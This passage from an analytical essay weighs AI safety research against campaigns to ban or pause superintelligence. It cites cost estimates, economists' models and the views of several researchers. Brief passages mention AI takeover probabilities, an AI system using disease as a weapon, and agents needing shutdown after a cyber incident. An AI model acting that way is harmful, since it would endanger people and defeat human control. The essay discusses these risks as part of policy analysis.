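If ControlAI's figures were right and the group won a ban after one year's spending, the first $50 million would reduce risk far more per dollar than research does in the example above. Even if the ban delayed superintelligence by only five years, a 10-point increase in the probability of a ban would cut the risk by 1.3 points, or 2.5 points per $100 million, against 0.79 for research. The next $450 million would add 20 points of probability but cut the risk by only 0.56 points per $100 million, less than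 research. If winning took four years at $50 million a year, the smaller budget would also reduce risk slightly less per dollar than research.

But the probabilities come "mostly" from "gut feeling", according to a footnote that lists six barriers the group considered. For example, the ban has to become one of the top ten political issues in the US and in two or three other major countries. China also has to join, or the countries that support the ban have to be strong enough to deter it. A 10% chance of passing all six barriers requires an average chance of 68% at each, given success at the earlier ones. With 50% at each, the total would be 1.6%.

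In the online discussion of *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, one reader complained that the article doesn't explain why the larger figure is 30% rather than 3% or 0.3%. One author replied that two of them had guessed separately and reached similar numbers. He had first multiplied together his estimates of the chance of passing each barrier, but suspected that the long list had made the result too low. That suspicion is reasonable, but two colleagues who share a plan and a workplace aren't independent forecasters.

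ControlAI's record is better evidence. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports that about three full-time advisers started with no contacts in December 2024 and got 125 British politicians to sign the group's statement within 16 months. The paper ranks this among the fastest and cheapest campaigns it found in recent British politics. In Canada, one employee with no policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about six months.

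This shows that politicians will listen, which many people in AI safety had doubted. It is much weaker evidence that they would support a ban. The statement's signatories call superintelligence a threat to security and ask Britain to introduce binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, but the statement doesn't mention a ban. A politician can sign it without giving up anything. Also, most frontier companies are American, and the group had met 18 members of Congress.

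### Other published comparisons

Economists have asked the broader question of how much society should spend in total on reducing AI risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million that US agencies typically use as the value of one American life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of GDP per person.

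Jones then allows for the chance that the money does little good. In his main case, there is a 1% risk of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, even if nobody cares about future generations. Because the inputs are uncertain, he also ran ten million simulations with random values. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs, usually because the risk was low and money did little to reduce it.

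His formula for risk has the same exponential form as the simple model above, plus a term for risk that no spending can remove. In his main case, the quantity that corresponds to *keT* is about 1.1, just past the point where time and effort become substitutes. If the danger is 20 years away instead of ten, the best yearly spending falls to 10.2% of GDP, because more years of work make up for less work each year.

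Jones's weakest input is the effectiveness of spending, which he chose rather than measured. In his main case, spending 1% of American GDP every year for ten years, nearly $3 trillion, would cut the risk by about 0.03 percentage points. The research in the cost example above cuts it by 0.8 points for $100 million, over 600,000 times as much per dollar. The cost example starts from a 30% risk and Jones starts from 1%, but that explains only a small part of the gap. Both estimates of effectiveness are guesses, and evidence about safety research can't yet rule out either.

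*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Growiec and Prettner, reaches a similar conclusion about the total. It finds that a government acting in everyone's interest would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the danger, even using risk estimates from the bottom of the expert range. That figure is the value of complete safety, which nobody can offer. Neither paper covers how to divide the money between research and restraint. Jones assumes that AI development will go ahead, and Growiec and Prettner assume in their estimate that nobody can stop it.

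*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* estimates the value of a single career in microdooms, each a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. It assumes that a field of 100,000 people would cut the risk by 20 percentage points, with each extra person adding less than the one before, and finds that one more person averts 49 microdooms. In the easier case above, a campaigner could match that by raising the chance of a five-year delay by about 1 in 2,600 over a career. The estimate depends heavily on the size of the field. On a simple logarithmic curve, 49 microdooms corresponds to a field of about 350 people, and with 1,000 people the estimate drops to 17.

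*Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* also compares research with policy. The grantmaking specialists who responded valued a 5% improvement in American AI policy about as much as 13 more academics doing technical AI work, or an extra $8.1 million for a good grantmaker. One commenter, who admitted to being biased, thought this far too pessimistic about policy, because the US government can make binding rules for all the leading laboratories. Another pointed out that the best AI think tanks were asking for only $2–5 million. The respondents' valuation may be right, but it is hard to say what a 5% improvement in policy would be, let alone measure one.

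Michael Dickens reviewed 77 organisations for the research group Rethink Priorities, looking for neglected projects, and chose policy advocacy over technical research. Dickens based this choice on neglectedness rather than a calculation of risk reduced per dollar. The review's summary puts spending on getting safety ideas adopted at less than 10% of spending on research, and Dickens cites an estimate from LinkedIn data of three governance researchers for every advocate. Dickens made no serious attempt to measure the totals, spent three months on the review and has no background in policy.

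Few better comparisons exist. Participants in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* explain that AI safety groups can get money without publishing estimates of their own effectiveness, and that publishing one might expose a weakness. The field also changes so fast that estimates soon go out of date.

### Who recommends what

People who want nearly all effort to go into a ban mostly doubt that anyone will learn to align superintelligence in time. Miotti and colleagues argue that not building it is the only way to avoid extinction that experts can agree on. Yudkowsky and Soares think people at their present level of ability shouldn't attempt alignment at all. Dickens, who considers a moratorium the best outcome, thinks both research and policy will probably fail but is more hopeful about policy. Dickens thinks researchers are nowhere close to solving alignment, whereas California's legislature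 passed an AI safety bill that only the governor's veto stopped.

If they are right that research does almost nothing, *k* is close to zero, and a temporary halt in this model only postpones the catastrophe. Supporters of a ban therefore need either a permanent one or another use for the time, such as enhancing human intelligence. A supporter in the discussion of ControlAI's plan says that a ban is a requirement for survival, so there is no point in adding up the likely effects of campaigning for one. That would follow only if every other route were hopeless. If research has even a small chance of working, it is worth estimating what the campaign would do.

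Lifland, who wants a pause and then an international deal, thinks it will take many years to make the risk very small. In the model, that means a low *ke* and a high value for long delays. But he would end the pause rather than let China win.

Carlsmith expects quick early gains from safety research and doubts that a halt could last for decades, and he supports serious effort on both research and restraint. He agrees that someone highly confident that only a decades-long ban could save humanity should concentrate on that, but he thinks such confidence is unjustified. He also points out that even if restraint is unlikely to work, it doesn't follow that something else would help more.

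Amodei recommends both pacing and research. His hopes for an extra year or two imply a high *ke*, and he sees little chance of a lasting global pause. In the model, those two beliefs favour research and short delays. He also gives more weight than the others to the benefits of AI and to the danger of authoritarian states getting ahead.

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks plans by how much political will they need. Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, in which countries cooperate and allow ten years for safety work, and at 75% under Plan E, in which hardly anyone makes an effort. A fall from 75% to 7% over ten years corresponds to a *ke* of about 0.24, close to the easier case above. Yet he advises people to work mainly on Plans C and D, which need less political will and depend heavily on the staff and leaders of AI companies. Extra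 effort may do more good on those plans, even though Plan A would be safer.

Bostrom comes closest to putting research first, recommending only a brief pause before full deployment. His advice depends on a late burst of progress in safety research and on a much higher estimate of how many people would die during a delay.

| Who | Main recommendation | How far research can lower the risk | Prospects for restraint |
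|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and colleagues | An international ban | No method that experts agree on | About 10% for $50m a year |
| Dickens | Policy advocacy | Probably not enough in time | Uncertain, but better than for research |
| Lifland | A pause, then an international deal | Very far, but only over many years | Worth trying hard before giving up |
| Carlsmith | Both together | Quickly at first | Possible, but hard to sustain for decades |
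| Amodei | Pacing plus research | Greatly, in a year or two | A lasting global pause is very unlikely |
| Greenblatt | Plans that need less political will | From 75% to 7% with ten years and strong effort | Too uncertain to rely on |
| Bostrom | Fast progress, then a short pause | Very quickly, late in development | A long pause isn't worth its harm |

### Other uses of effort

Some protective work is neither restraint nor alignment research, but much of it, including information security, makes one of them more effective. If a rival stole a leading company's model weights, the leader might feel forced to hurry. In the easier case, the risk would rise from 20.1% to 22.2% if the theft brought superintelligence forward from two years away to 18 months. Security work that lowered the chance of such a theft from 50% to 40% would therefore reduce the risk by about 0.2 percentage points, a quarter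 as much as 10% more research would.

Security also protects the time gained through restraint, so people who want a long American pause should value security more than people who expect a race. The main exception is people who rely on the threat of sabotage to hold rivals back.

Defences against pandemics lower the background risk, so they matter most if a delay is long. Suppose better vaccines and earlier detection of outbreaks cut the yearly chance of a non-AI existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.05%. That would reduce the total risk by 0.1 percentage points over two years and by about 1.6 points over 32 years. These defences would save lives even if superintelligence were never built. They would also give some protection against an AI system that tried to use a disease as a weapon, though nobody can say how much.

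Cyber defence is more useful against the AI agents of the next few years than against superintelligence. Better-defended hospitals and power grids would limit the damage from an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, and might give people time to shut down the agents responsible. A system much more capable than any human would probably find a way past most human-built defences. Cyber defence is still well worth funding, but mostly for reasons other than loss of control.

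Transparency laws have unusually broad support among people who disagree about a pause. Amodei wants companies to complete a risk assessment each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and to tell the public about serious incidents. He also wants mandatory outside testing and embedded evaluators. Lifland, who thinks Amodei's plan for slowing down is far too weak, supports all of these.

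Such a law helps if someone acts on what it reveals. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a dangerous model shows clear warning signs, and that its developer would then hold it back 50% of the time without outside scrutiny and 70% of the time with it. If holding the model back would prevent a catastrophe half the time, the law cuts the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. That is slightly more than the cut from a 10% increase in research in the easier case.

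As a modest addition, Dickens suggests making companies' published safety policies legally binding. At present, a company that is about to break its own rule can rewrite it. Dickens doubts that binding policies would be enough to prevent extinction but thinks they should be easy to promote. The danger of easy laws is that politicians may feel they have dealt with the problem. Dickens looked briefly at past cases and found that weak regulation led to stronger regulation more often than not.

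### How to divide the effort

Most kinds of work have diminishing returns, so the next dollar may do more good outside the most important field. Suppose that doubling the money for research would do three times as much good as doubling the money for advocacy, and that in each field every doubling does the same amount of good. The ideal split is then three-quarters for research and one-quarter for advocacy. If advocacy now gets a tenth as much as research, the next dollar does about 3.3 times as much good in advocacy, even though research is the more important field.

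This is the best argument for Dickens's recommendation, and it doesn't depend on sharing Dickens's pessimism about alignment. But campaigns don't always have smooth returns, because a small one may achieve nothing until it is large enough for politicians to notice. PauseAI, a protest group that has spent about $600,000 since 2023, says a member of the European Parliament told it that she agreed with its aims but couldn't act without public support. If that is typical, the first few million dollars could achieve far less than the next few million.

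Personal fit can easily outweigh a difference of this size. Even if the average researcher does three times as much good as the average campaigner, someone who would be an average researcher but five times as effective as the average campaigner should campaign. A gifted machine-learning engineer with no patience for meetings should probably do research. ControlAI's success with junior staff suggests that advocates don't need political connections, at least to get a first meeting. Changing careers is also harder than redirecting money, so people choosing a career should give more weight to skills that will still be useful if the plan fails.

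Automation may gradually change which skills are scarce. Carlsmith notes that restraint is probably harder to speed up with large amounts of AI labour than technical research is, because it depends on the decisions of people and institutions. If AI systems can soon run most routine safety research experiments, more of the remaining work for humans will be persuading, negotiating and deciding what to trust.

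Restraint compares better with safety research when superintelligence is closer, because extra research has less time to work. In the easier case, a campaign for a five-year delay has to raise the chance of that delay by 15 percentage points to match 10% more research if superintelligence is five years away, by 6 points if it is two years away, and by 3 points if it is one year away. But a shorter timeline also leaves less time to pass a law or negotiate a treaty, so a campaign that needs five years to build support would be a poor use of money.

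Gan finds that a company should usually do more of its safety work early, because knowledge gained early protects every later model. The exception is when research is becoming more productive very quickly. Someone who expects much better research tools next year might reasonably save some, but not all, of their money for them.

Someone who thinks the easier and harder cases are equally likely should average the benefits in each. Ten per cent more research would then cut the risk by about 0.45 points, five extra years by 7.7 and 30 extra years by 16.5. The required increase would be about 6 points for the five-year delay and just under 3 for the 30-year halt. Much of the long halt's value comes from the possibility that alignment is hard.

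A small donor with $1,000 should usually give it all to whichever option looks best after correcting for weak evidence, rather than split it among four groups, because a gift that size barely changes the returns in any field. A foundation that provides a large share of a field's money has good reason to support several approaches whose success depends on different things. Returns fall as its grants grow, and its mistakes affect everyone in the field.

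Large funders can also look for work that is useful under several views. Research on making automated alignment researchers trustworthy would help if alignment turned out to be fairly easy, and would also help people use a long halt well. Better ways of checking how companies use their compute would support a treaty, a national cap or a company's voluntary promise. These projects may never be anyone's first choice, but their value doesn't depend on knowing how hard alignment is.
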